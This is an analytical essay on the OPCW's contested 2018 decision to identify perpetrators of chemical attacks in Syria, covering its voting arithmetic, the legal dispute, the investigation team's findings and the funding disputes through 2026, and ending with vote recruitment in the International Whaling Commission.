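The OPCW checks that its 193 members destroy their chemical weapons and that their chemical industries do not make new ones. The members make decisions in an annual Conference and in the smaller Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat carries out the inspections. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta had killed hundreds of people. Reports of chemical attacks continued, and in 2014 the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, set up a Fact-Finding Mission to look into them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on such a mission, and the International Peace Institute (2017) describes it as an exercise of the Director-General's inherent power to uphold the treaty.

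The mission's mandate was to establish the facts of alleged attacks, such as whether people in an opposition-held town had died from sarin, but not to identify who was responsible. *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob, 2019) reports that by early 2019 the mission had investigated more than 80 allegations and found that chemical weapons had been used, or very probably used, in 41 cases.

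In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It examined 11 cases. It blamed the Syrian army for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State for two attacks with sulphur mustard. It reached no conclusion in the other five. Russia voted to extend the mandate in 2016 but vetoed a further extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism issued its report on Khan Shaykhun. Another Russian veto in November ended the mechanism.

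The head of Russia's delegation gave its reasons in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov 2018), the speech that opened its case at the OPCW. He complained that the investigators had not visited the sites, had ignored the rules for handling evidence and had accepted the opposition's accounts. His complaint about visits had some basis. Becker-Jakob acknowledges that fighting sometimes kept OPCW inspectors from meeting their own standards for site visits and sampling, but thinks they compensated by comparing several kinds of evidence and explaining their methods openly.

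Russia's proposed replacement would have given the Security Council a larger role in choosing the investigators and in deciding, after the investigation, who was responsible. Most Council members rejected it, presumably because Russia could then have vetoed a finding against its ally Syria.

### Calling the special session

Two events in the spring of 2018 made the gap more pressing. In March a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed by Soviet scientists, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In April, after a reported chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites, relying on their own intelligence, before the OPCW's inspectors had reported.

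On 18 May a French-led group of 34 countries called for a special session of the OPCW's Conference. Britain sent the formal request on 29 May, with Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Poland, Romania and the United States. More than 64 states backed it, meeting the requirement of a third of the membership. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the session was only the fourth of its kind in 21 years. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela issued a joint statement doubting the sponsors' motives but could not prevent the meeting.

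Britain circulated a draft decision on 13 June, consulted other governments and sent out a substantially revised text on 22 June, which 30 other states supported. In *International Justice Trends in Microcosm at the OPCW*, a commentary published by Amnesty International, Cannock (2018) regrets that the sponsors removed a specific reference to accountability. The preamble of the final decision still affirms that those responsible for chemical attacks should be held accountable.

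### The votes of 26 and 27 June

The OPCW had rarely voted on anything important. War on the Rocks' *Confrontation at the OPCW*, written before the session, describes its "ethos of decision-making by consensus" and its reluctance to appear coercive. On the first morning, the 152 states attending had to vote even on the agenda, which they adopted by 98 votes to 9, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). China, Cuba, Iran, Laos, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Belarus, Botswana, Kazakhstan, Uganda and Uzbekistan voted for the agenda but against the British proposal the next day, so even some opponents of attribution were willing to debate it.

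Five states then tried to amend the British text. Kazakhstan's amendment lost by 22 votes to 76, Belarus's by 23 to 78, Venezuela's by 21 to 78, Iran's by 19 to 79 and Burundi's by 23 to 78. Britain and France spoke against each one. The roll calls show that opposition to the final decision went beyond Russia's usual supporters. India and South Africa both voted against the decision, although India had opposed all five amendments and South Africa had supported them.

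Russia and China had submitted a rival draft about strengthening the OPCW against the threat of chemical weapons. They withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi, which Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Venezuela supported. Russia and China probably hoped a small African sponsor would attract votes they could not. But the Conference voted on the British draft first, and Burundi withdrew its own after the British one passed.

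The final vote was 82 to 24, and 25 delegations explained their positions afterwards. Meier (2018), in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*, writes that OPCW members had never before used a majority vote to change the organization's procedures so radically. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, called the decision "totally unprecedented" for the OPCW's mandate, according to VCDNP's *Angela Kane Interviewed about OPCW's New Attribution Right* (2018). In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (2018), Syria's ambassador claimed that the sponsors had won through threats and intimidation, but he gave no example.

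### How 82 votes out of 193 were enough

Only yes and no votes counted towards the two-thirds majority. There were 106, so Britain needed 71. It got 82, from only 42 percent of the members.

McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, and Meier both count 26 abstentions. If they are right, another 20 states attended but neither voted nor abstained, and 41 did not attend. *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), The Trench's analysis of OPCW votes by region, gives 27, but the difference is too small to matter here.

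The 26 abstainers could have defeated the decision. If 18 of them had voted no, there would have been 42 votes against out of 124, and Britain would have needed 83 votes, one more than it got. If only 17 had, Britain's 82 votes would have been exactly two-thirds of 123, and the decision would still have passed.

The same 82 votes would have failed under most other rules.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result with 82 for and 24 against |
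|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of members present and voting (the rule used) | 71 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of members voting or abstaining | 88 | Fails |
| More than half of all members | 97 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129 | Fails |

The table does not prove that the sponsors would have lost under a different rule, because they would have tried harder to bring in the absent states. They had won 98 votes for the agenda the day before.

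Russia used these numbers to argue politically against the decision. Its representative correctly told the Executive Council in July that 111 of the 193 members had not supported it, but 169 had not opposed it either. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that the new powers were contrary to the position of the majority. He was counting every state that had abstained or been absent as an opponent.

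The majority also differed considerably from the Non-Aligned majority that had confronted Western governments in UNESCO. India and South Africa voted against the decision, as did Bolivia, Namibia, the Philippines, Uganda and Vietnam. Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Saudi Arabia and Singapore voted for it, while Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan abstained. Among the great powers, three permanent members of the Security Council voted for it, and Russia and China voted against.

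By The Trench's count, more states voted for the decision than against it in each of the OPCW's five regional groups. The Western and Eastern European groups together voted 46 to 2 in favour. The African, Asian and Latin American groups together voted 36 to 22 in favour, or 62 percent, which would have fallen short of two-thirds. The West therefore had real support among developing countries, but the margin was comfortable only because of Western and Eastern European votes.

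### What the decision allows

Paragraph 10 of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructs the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The Secretariat can take up a case only if the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and only if the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not already reported on it. Attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017 and at Saraqib in February 2018 immediately met both conditions. New attacks could also qualify, and the Secretariat does not need Syria's consent to open a case.

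The Secretariat sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. It must also preserve its information and share it with a UN body that prepares evidence on crimes in Syria for use in court. The decision gives the Secretariat no power to prosecute or punish anyone.

Paragraphs 19 and 20 cover the rest of the world. In paragraph 19, the members affirm that whenever someone uses chemical weapons on a member's territory, those responsible should be identified, including organizers and sponsors. Under paragraph 20, a state investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the culprits, and he can bring in outside specialists.

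Paragraph 20 requires the affected state to ask for help in identifying the culprit, so it suits a case like Salisbury, where a government suspects foreign agents. It is of little use against a government that gasses its own population, because that government is unlikely to ask. This is presumably why the sponsors wrote a separate paragraph for Syria.

### Did the majority amend the treaty?

Russia argued that the OPCW could take on attribution only through a formal amendment to the Convention, which a single no vote can defeat, and that assigning blame to a state was the Security Council's responsibility. Iran and Syria likewise argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame. Ecuador was milder, saying that any decision that might imply an amendment should be made by consensus.

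The claim about the Security Council is the weaker of the two. The Russian delegate said after the vote, in his second *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that attribution is an important part of that authority. But naming an attacker does not in itself coerce anyone, and the Security Council had never been the only body to do it. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council, whose members have no veto, had asked a commission of inquiry to identify those responsible for abuses in Syria where possible. By March 2019 the commission had listed 37 chemical attacks and held the Syrian government responsible for 32 of them.

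Orakhelashvili (2020) argues in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* that the majority broke the Convention, but he accepts that establishing responsibility is not enforcement and so does not belong to the Security Council alone.

He has a better argument about what the OPCW can do in practice. The Council had ordered Syria to give the Joint Investigative Mechanism full access to places, people and materials, and no OPCW organ can issue such an order. But the order he quotes also requires Syria to cooperate with the OPCW and its Director-General, and nothing in the passage limits that duty to the mechanism's lifetime.

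The supporters were open about getting around the veto. Albania, Germany, Sweden and others said they were acting because the mechanism had not been renewed. The General Assembly had responded to Soviet vetoes in much the same way in 1950, when it adopted Uniting for Peace. Cannock welcomed the result but warned that taking a dispute from the Security Council to the OPCW would make the OPCW more political and cast doubt on its impartiality.

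The dispute over amendment is closer. The supporters relied mainly on the Conference's broad power to make decisions under Article VIII of the Convention. The same article directs the Conference to promote the treaty's object and purpose and to review compliance, and the Secretariat must carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. The sponsors also cited a paragraph in the Convention's verification annex that requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. Paragraph 10 of the decision closely follows that wording, probably on purpose.

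Sossai (2019), in *Identifying the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria*, also treats the matter as one of interpretation, asking what legal basis there is for reading the existing Convention as allowing the OPCW to identify perpetrators. The American delegation also argued that, since OPCW staff had already done this work for the joint mechanism, there was no reason to think they could not do it again.

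Orakhelashvili begins his reply with the principle, set out by the International Court of Justice in 1996, that a resolution can meet every voting requirement and still exceed an organization's powers. He grants that Article VIII describes the OPCW's tasks so broadly that attribution may not fall entirely outside them, but he objects to giving the task to the Secretariat. In his view, a new task must be of the same general kind as those the treaty already assigns, and the Secretariat's job is to verify what weapons states possess, not to judge what they did in a war. Doubts about compliance are supposed to go to the Executive Council and then to the Conference. The Conference could perhaps have set up its own body to investigate them, but it handed the matter to international staff without saying what would happen if they made a mistake.

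Parts of this argument are hard to accept. The Convention bans using chemical weapons as well as possessing them, and it provides for investigations of alleged use, so it did not limit inspectors to checking stockpiles. Orakhelashvili himself quotes the clause on delegated functions. Under the decision, the Secretariat's reports do go to the Executive Council, which still has to decide what to do about them. He also cites the OPCW's failure to set up such a body when chemical weapons were used in Iraq in the early 1990s, but the OPCW did not exist until 1997.

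His point about safeguards is stronger. The decision set no standard of proof, gave an accused government no right of reply and provided no appeal. Under the Convention, the Secretariat had collected evidence and governments had evaluated it. Meier, who supports attribution, feared that the decision's change to this division of work would expose the inspectors to more political pressure.

The majority probably stayed within the Convention when it asked the Secretariat to gather and report evidence of who carried out an attack. Its legal case would have been weaker if it had let the staff declare a state in breach or impose a penalty. The decision gave the OPCW less power than Kalamanov implied when he warned that it would become "quasi-prosecutory". Anthony does not expect the OPCW to become a law enforcement agency, though he thinks its staff will have to learn what police and prosecutors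 need from them.

No court has ruled on whether the OPCW may identify perpetrators. The Convention lets the Conference or the Executive Council seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, with the General Assembly's authorization, but the winning side had no reason to ask for one. In October 2025 Russia's ambassador was still saying that the OPCW had no such right, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). Orakhelashvili argues that if the decision exceeded the OPCW's powers, the cost of carrying it out is not a valid expense of the organization, and members need not cooperate with the investigators.

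### The votes of November 2018

The new team of about ten specialists needed money, which gave Russia another chance to stop it. In October the OPCW's draft budget for 2019 fell one vote short of the 28 it needed in the Executive Council, with 27 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. A Russian alternative received 6 votes in favour and 21 against.

The budget went to the full Conference in The Hague on 19 and 20 November, a month after five opponents and eight abstainers had stopped it in the Council. Russia and Iran insisted on a vote, the first on a budget in the OPCW's history, according to the Gulf Times. Members rejected three amendments from the two countries and then passed the budget by 99 to 27, with 18 abstentions. The Conference counts votes differently from the Council, and under its rule 84 votes would have been enough.

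The budget rose by 3.6 percent to just under €70 million, of which €2 million to €2.5 million was to help pay for the team. The 99 votes for the budget are not a good measure of support for attribution, because the budget also funded everything else the OPCW does. The Trench notes that other issues affected these votes, such as spending on cooperation in the peaceful uses of chemistry, and that some states had objected to moving unspent funds to the investigators.

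In a separate vote of 94 to 26, with 23 abstentions, members approved a computer fund to support the June decision. Computer security was a concern at the time because in April Dutch intelligence had caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to break into its networks.

The minority did better where a text needed consensus. A conference to review the Convention opened on 21 November and ended without an agreed final document. In *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, Sanders-Zakre (2018) blames the failure on disputes over Syria and attribution, and reports that Syria opposed any mention of the joint mechanism's findings.

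Russia and China also asked the November Conference to set up a working group, open to all members, to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision. They could present this as ordinary oversight of a new power, but Peter Wilson, the British ambassador, called it an attempt to wreck the decision. The proposal failed by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions. Iran, Pakistan, South Africa, Cuba and Palestine were among the states that voted for it. It would have failed even if every abstaining state had supported it.

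## What the OPCW majority gained and lost, 2018–2026

The budget that OPCW members passed in November 2018 helped pay for the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports, blaming the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in four and the Islamic State in one. Over the same years OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and kept Russia off the Executive Council. But in November 2026 members had still not paid about a quarter of the year's budget, and the United States, which had voted for attribution in 2018, owed most of it.

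### The five reports

The first report covered three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in Hama province. The team concluded that Syrian Su-22 aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on the 24th and 30th, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on the 25th. According to TRT World's *Syrian regime air force behind chemical attacks, OPCW team finds*, the attacks affected more than 100 people. Santiago Oñate-Laborde, who led the team, said such attacks would have happened only on orders from Syria's senior military command.

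The fifth report (OPCW, 2026) concerns a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita, another town in Hama province, and gives the dates of the earlier reports.

| Date of report | Attack | Chemical | Whom the team blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |
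| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |

The Tiger Forces were a Syrian unit that directed helicopters the air force had assigned to it. The Marea report shows that the team was willing to blame someone other than Assad, but it is a weak test of impartiality because it blamed the Islamic State, which Russia and the Western powers were all fighting.

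### How the team reached its findings

The 2018 decision set no standard of proof, so the team chose one. It names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" they were responsible. International commissions of inquiry generally use this standard, which is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The team also says that it only establishes facts and cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. That keeps it within the narrower reading of the Convention, on which the majority's legal case was strongest.

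The decision did not require the team to hear from the accused, but the team invited Syria to send evidence and offered to meet its officials wherever they liked. Assad's government supplied no evidence that the team could use, but said publicly that its enemies had staged attacks to incriminate it. The Kafr Zeita report shows how the team tested that claim.

The cylinder fell in a valley on the evening of 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and killing nobody. Laboratory results fit chlorine escaping from the top of the cylinder. The rust on its neck contained seven times as much chloride as the rust on its body, and 21 times as much of a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the paint. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show the brass of the broken valve as red-brown, a colour that chlorine gas produces and corrosion soon covers. This counts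 against the possibility that somebody staged the attack by bringing in a used cylinder and filming actors pretending to be ill. An old cylinder would have lost that colour, and the team knew of no earlier attack with such a cylinder since 2014.

The damage to the cylinder also helped show how it had arrived. A ballistics expert calculated that it had hit the ground at 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of a right angle. The valley's sides are at most 30 metres high. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from that height would land at about 24 metres per second, and it would have to fall more than 730 metres to reach 120.

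Another expert simulated over 40,000 trajectories, which left three possibilities: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550 metres, or an aeroplane below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and an aeroplane would have needed a flight path that did not fit their accounts. Assad's armed opponents had no manned aircraft. Russia had aircraft in the area, but the team found no indication that it had taken part.

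Syria had also argued that a chemical attack on an open valley made no military sense, but the valley was not an empty target. The cylinder landed beside two ventilation openings in a cave system, about 300 metres from a hospital.

The investigators started work more than seven years after the attack and never reached the town. They could not establish who had given the order, and the published report leaves out the commanders' names. They also relied partly on the attack's resemblance to others they had already blamed on the same forces. A reader who rejected the earlier reports would give that resemblance little weight, but the evidence from the cylinder does not depend on it.

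The challenge to the findings on Douma was more awkward because it came partly from inside the OPCW. In 2019 somebody leaked a paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought two cylinders there had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia and Syria took it as support for their claim that the attack was staged. An inquiry ordered by the Director-General found in 2020 that Henderson and another former inspector had broken confidentiality rules, but this did not answer his engineering argument. The team addressed that argument in its third report, for which it commissioned its own ballistic analysis, and concluded that a helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the chlorine had killed 43 people.

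Governments' opinions of the team are poor evidence of its quality. The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026) quotes the European Union expressing "full confidence" in the team's impartiality, but EU governments had voted to create the team. Russia had rejected the team before it investigated anything.

### The suspension of Syria

The majority on the Executive Council responded to the Ltamenah report on 9 July 2020 by giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the attacks, reveal any chemical weapons it still had, and correct the declaration it had made on joining the OPCW in 2013. Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* (2026) that Assad's government did none of this in time.

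In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among those against. The majority was safer than in 2018, because 29 abstainers would have had to vote no to defeat the suspension, compared with 18 for the 2018 decision on attribution.

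The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2026), called the suspension of Syria's voting rights the first such sanction on a member. Assad lost little, because Syria had only one vote in 193 and remained a member with the same right to attend meetings and the same duty to disarm. In November 2023 the Conference went further and urged members to prevent transfers to Syria of toxic chemicals and equipment that could be used to make weapons. The United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist* records Russia's delegate replying that Syria had fully met its obligations to eliminate its chemical weapons.

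### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fled on 8 December 2024 as rebels took Damascus. The new government accepted the OPCW's mandates, including that of its investigative team. In February 2025 a member of the team entered Syria, the first to do so. That September, Syrian officials gave the team documents on Kafr Zeita, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

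Syria had declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports that information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others. In May 2026 inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared weapons, and in June Syria added weapons, materials and storage sites to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria's foreign minister, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, said the country has also handed over more than 100,000 official documents. The Syrian state agency SANA reported that in early November inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

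These discoveries show that Russia was wrong in 2023 about Syria's compliance, but not who carried out any particular attack. The new government has accepted the team's findings, but many of its members had fought Assad, so its acceptance is not neutral confirmation. The bombs are better evidence because OPCW inspectors verified them.

Under the 2021 decision, the suspension would end once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the measures demanded in 2020. The Conference relaxed this condition in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights in light of "any progress made" and added that this set no precedent. Abdulghany notes that 19 of 26 outstanding issues remained open on 29 June 2026, but the Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign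 Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) reports that the proposal had 66 co-sponsors.

Keeping the original condition would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's concealment. The members could also relax their own penalty much more easily than American officials could relax the laws that cut off US funding to UNESCO.

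Attribution did not make Assad give up his chemical weapons. He held out for more than three years after Syria lost its OPCW vote, until a war removed him from power. But the 2018 decision gave the OPCW an archive of evidence for future trials and staff who could use the access it gained after his fall. Since June 2025, its Office of Special Missions has handled this work, and it still has attacks to attribute.

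### How Russia resisted without leaving

Russia stayed in the OPCW but refused to recognize the team or pay for it. In January 2019 its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, told the newspaper Izvestia that Russia would not pay the contribution "imposed by the West" and hoped its closest partners would also refuse. The OPCW had planned to fund the new work from its 2016 budget surplus. Shulgin wanted Russia's share back and threatened to deduct it from the country's 2019 dues, according to Topky.sk's *Rusko hrozí, že nezaplatí celý príspevok do rozpočtu OPCW na rok 2019*. He denied that Russia was trying to deprive the OPCW of its budget.

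At the end of 2023, Russia was still withholding the part of its OPCW dues that funds the team. In Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023), the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, says that Russia and some partners will continue to do so, though she accepts that members are obliged to pay regular contributions. Russia presumably argues that the team is illegal, so members have no legal obligation to fund it.

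Russia was probably withholding very little money. Its share of OPCW dues in 2019 was about 2.4 percent, so if the team cost €2.5 million a year, Russia was holding back around €60,000 a year. It also ran little risk of losing its vote. As in the UN, that happens only when a member owes two full years' dues. The team accounted for less than 4 percent of the budget, so a state that withheld only that part would take more than fifty years to reach the limit. Russia could therefore continue its protest indefinitely, but it could not stop the investigations this way.

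### Russia's defeats in the Executive Council elections

The majority could also vote Russia off the Executive Council. The Conference elects the Council's members for two-year terms, with seats reserved for each region. In November 2023 Russia, Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania competed for three Eastern European seats. Russia came last and lost its place for the first time in the OPCW's history, as Europa Liberă Moldova's *Rusia își pierde locul în conducerea organizației mondiale pentru arme chimice* reported.

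TASS (2026), Russia's state news agency, reports that Russia received 65 votes in 2023, one short of the 66 required. Even with one more vote, Russia would almost certainly still have lost, because all three rivals had more. Russia failed again in 2024, and in 2025 it received 51 votes. According to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, Slovenia received 122, Slovakia 107 and Ukraine 99.

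On 24 November 2026 Russia stood against Poland and Estonia for two Council seats. Its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, appealed for support and offered to discuss the Asian group's proposal to add seats, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy* (2026). Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46. Still, many more states voted for Russia than had voted against suspending Syria. Some of Russia's supporters may think a major chemical power belongs on the Council whatever it has done.

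Tarabrin complained afterwards, in remarks reported by TASS, that countries sharing the same military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council. He meant members of NATO and the EU. That share matters because decisions of substance need 28 votes, so any 14 members can block one. To pass one, those 14 would need another 14 votes.

He also blamed an "unfair voting formula" that had forced Russia's supporters to vote for its rivals. The results fit his description, since the three totals add up to 274, which is what 137 ballots would produce if each had to name two countries. In that case, 46 ballots named Russia and one rival, and the other 91 named both Poland and Estonia. But the formula did not decide the election, because Russia would still have lost to each rival by 91 votes to 46 if its supporters had been able to vote for it alone.

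Russia's deputy envoy, Azar Dzhioev, objected that outsiders were choosing Eastern Europe's representatives. In TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026), he warns that any member could now demand a vote to reject another region's nominee. The Convention gives his objection some support, because it says that Eastern European states should designate the region's five Council members. It also says that one of the five should, as a rule, be the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, which Russia could reasonably claim to be.

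But Britain said in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) that the "overwhelming majority" of the Eastern European group did not support Russia's candidacy. If the region's own states should choose, Russia has a weaker claim than Dzhioev suggests. The clause on chemical industry also allows exceptions.

Russia's opponents mainly answered that a state which breaks the Convention should not supervise it. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, repeated this after the 2026 vote and accused Russia of using banned chemicals as a weapon. The principle is sound, but the accusation rests mainly on findings by Ukraine and Western governments. The states that fought in 2018 for the OPCW to identify who is responsible for chemical attacks have therefore judged Russia without such a finding. According to UA.News' *Russia lost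 the election to the OPCW's governing body*, the OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the front line, and Ukraine is still asking it to name those responsible.

Russia's exclusion removed a likely opponent from the Council, where the 2019 budget had fallen one vote short. Russia kept its vote in the Conference.

### The unpaid budget of 2026

The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland, opened the November 2026 Conference by announcing that members had not paid about €20 million of the year's dues, roughly a quarter of the budget. She had told every division to pause operational work from 1 December and revise its plans for 2027, TASS reported. Коммерсантъ's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) quotes her as warning that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless members paid very soon.

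The United States was the OPCW's largest contributor and also owed it the most. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), the American chemical weapons expert Greg Koblentz said that by October the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for 2026. This left €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the shortfall that Dallafior announced the following month. The OPCW had already spent an €8 million reserve.

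Some of this may have been delay rather than refusal. The American budget year begins in October, and the United States often pays international bodies late in the calendar year. But the Trump administration had cut funding to several UN agencies and left other dues unpaid. On 24 November a State Department spokesperson declined to comment on specific payments to the OPCW and said that the United States valued its mission and efficient spending, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026).

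Unpaid American dues threatened the investigators' work far more than Russia's deliberate boycott had. The dues the United States left unpaid for one year were more than 200 times what Russia was probably withholding from the team each year. The United States had not lost a vote on attribution, and nothing in its reply suggests that it had turned against the policy.

A majority can see a dispute with a hostile contributor coming, and can set money aside or offer a concession. It has much less to offer a friendly government that stops paying for reasons unrelated to the organization. In 1984 UNESCO's members had a list of American complaints they could try to address. The OPCW's members had no comparable list, and Washington supported the decision they might have offered to reverse.

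Other members could have covered the American debt fairly easily. If the other 81 states that voted for attribution had split the €13.6 million equally, each would have paid about €168,000. But each state owes only its own assessed contribution, and governments that give extra usually choose how the money is used. In November Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, but El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) reports that both gifts were for specific funds and could not fill the gap in the general budget. That budget pays for travel, security and equipment that the inspectors also need.

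The cuts particularly threatened the OPCW's work in Syria. Dallafior's pause covered deployments there, although governments partly fund them through voluntary contributions. The Director-General's staff had estimated that the Syrian work would need an additional €12.3 million in 2027. At the same Conference, Syria's delegation asked for a timetable for finishing the inspections and destruction and for ending the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. The OPCW would struggle to promise dates without knowing whether it could pay for its inspectors' travel.

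## Votes recruited, paid for and threatened, 1982–2026

Syria's ambassador gave no example of the threats he blamed for the 2018 OPCW vote, but disputes in other organizations provide much better evidence of how governments win votes. Some governments have brought in new members, some have paid existing ones, and some have threatened to punish any member that voted against their wishes.

Small, poor states are the obvious targets. A new fishing harbour would be a minor item in Japan's aid budget but a major project for Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. The government of such a small state may also not care much about the issue being voted on.

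### Recruiting members for the Whaling Commission

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), created under a 1946 treaty, sets catch limits for its members' whalers. Any state can join by notifying the US government, even if it has no whalers or coast. Each member has one vote, and a change to the catch limits needs three-quarters of the yes and no votes. A member can exempt itself from a change by objecting within 90 days.

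The IWC had about 15 members in the early 1970s and nearly 40 by 1982, when opponents of whaling had enough votes to stop commercial hunting. On 23 July 1982 members adopted a moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the proposal needed three-quarters of 32 votes, or 24. It would have failed if two of its supporters had voted no.

Some of those supporters had help joining. Francisco Palacio, a former Greenpeace consultant, told Forbes for *The Not So Peaceful World of Greenpeace* (1991) that he and other campaigners had brought in at least half a dozen countries between 1978 and 1982, drafting their membership papers and choosing some of their delegates. This is largely one participant's story, and other new members, such as India and West Germany, hardly needed an outside group to decide for them. But the moratorium passed so narrowly that even a few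 recruited votes could have decided the outcome.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, which exempted them from the moratorium. The United States then threatened to reduce Japan's fishing rights in American waters, and Japan agreed to withdraw its objection. It continued to hunt whales under a clause that allows members to kill them for research.

Japan also sought votes. From the 1990s a growing number of Caribbean, African and Pacific states joined the International Whaling Commission (IWC) or moved to Japan's side, and many received Japanese fisheries aid. Atherton Martin resigned as Dominica's environment and fisheries minister in 2000, after his government opposed a South Pacific whale sanctuary against his advice. He blamed Japanese aid for the government's position. The following year Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, told Australia's ABC that Japan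 lacked military power and had to rely on diplomacy and development aid to win support. The Japanese government denied buying votes.

In June 2006, at a meeting in Saint Kitts and Nevis, Japan's side passed a resolution declaring that the moratorium was no longer necessary, by 33 votes to 32 with one abstention. Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which had all voted for the moratorium in 1982, now voted with Japan. But the moratorium stayed in force, because ending it would have taken 49 of the 65 votes.

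Opponents of whaling responded by recruiting again. Britain published a brochure urging more countries to join, and Croatia, Cyprus, Ecuador, Greece and Slovenia were among those that joined before or around the next meeting, in 2007. By then both sides had landlocked members, with Mongolia and Mali supporting Japan, and Austria and Switzerland opposing it. Recruitment had changed the simple majority twice, but neither side came near the three-quarters majority it needed to change the catch limits.

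By 2018, two decades of recruitment had won Japan a declaration with no legal effect. That September, members voted 41 to 27 against its proposal to allow some commercial whaling and ease the rules for setting catch limits. Japan announced in December that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also gave up hunting in the Antarctic, where its whalers had relied on the research clause.

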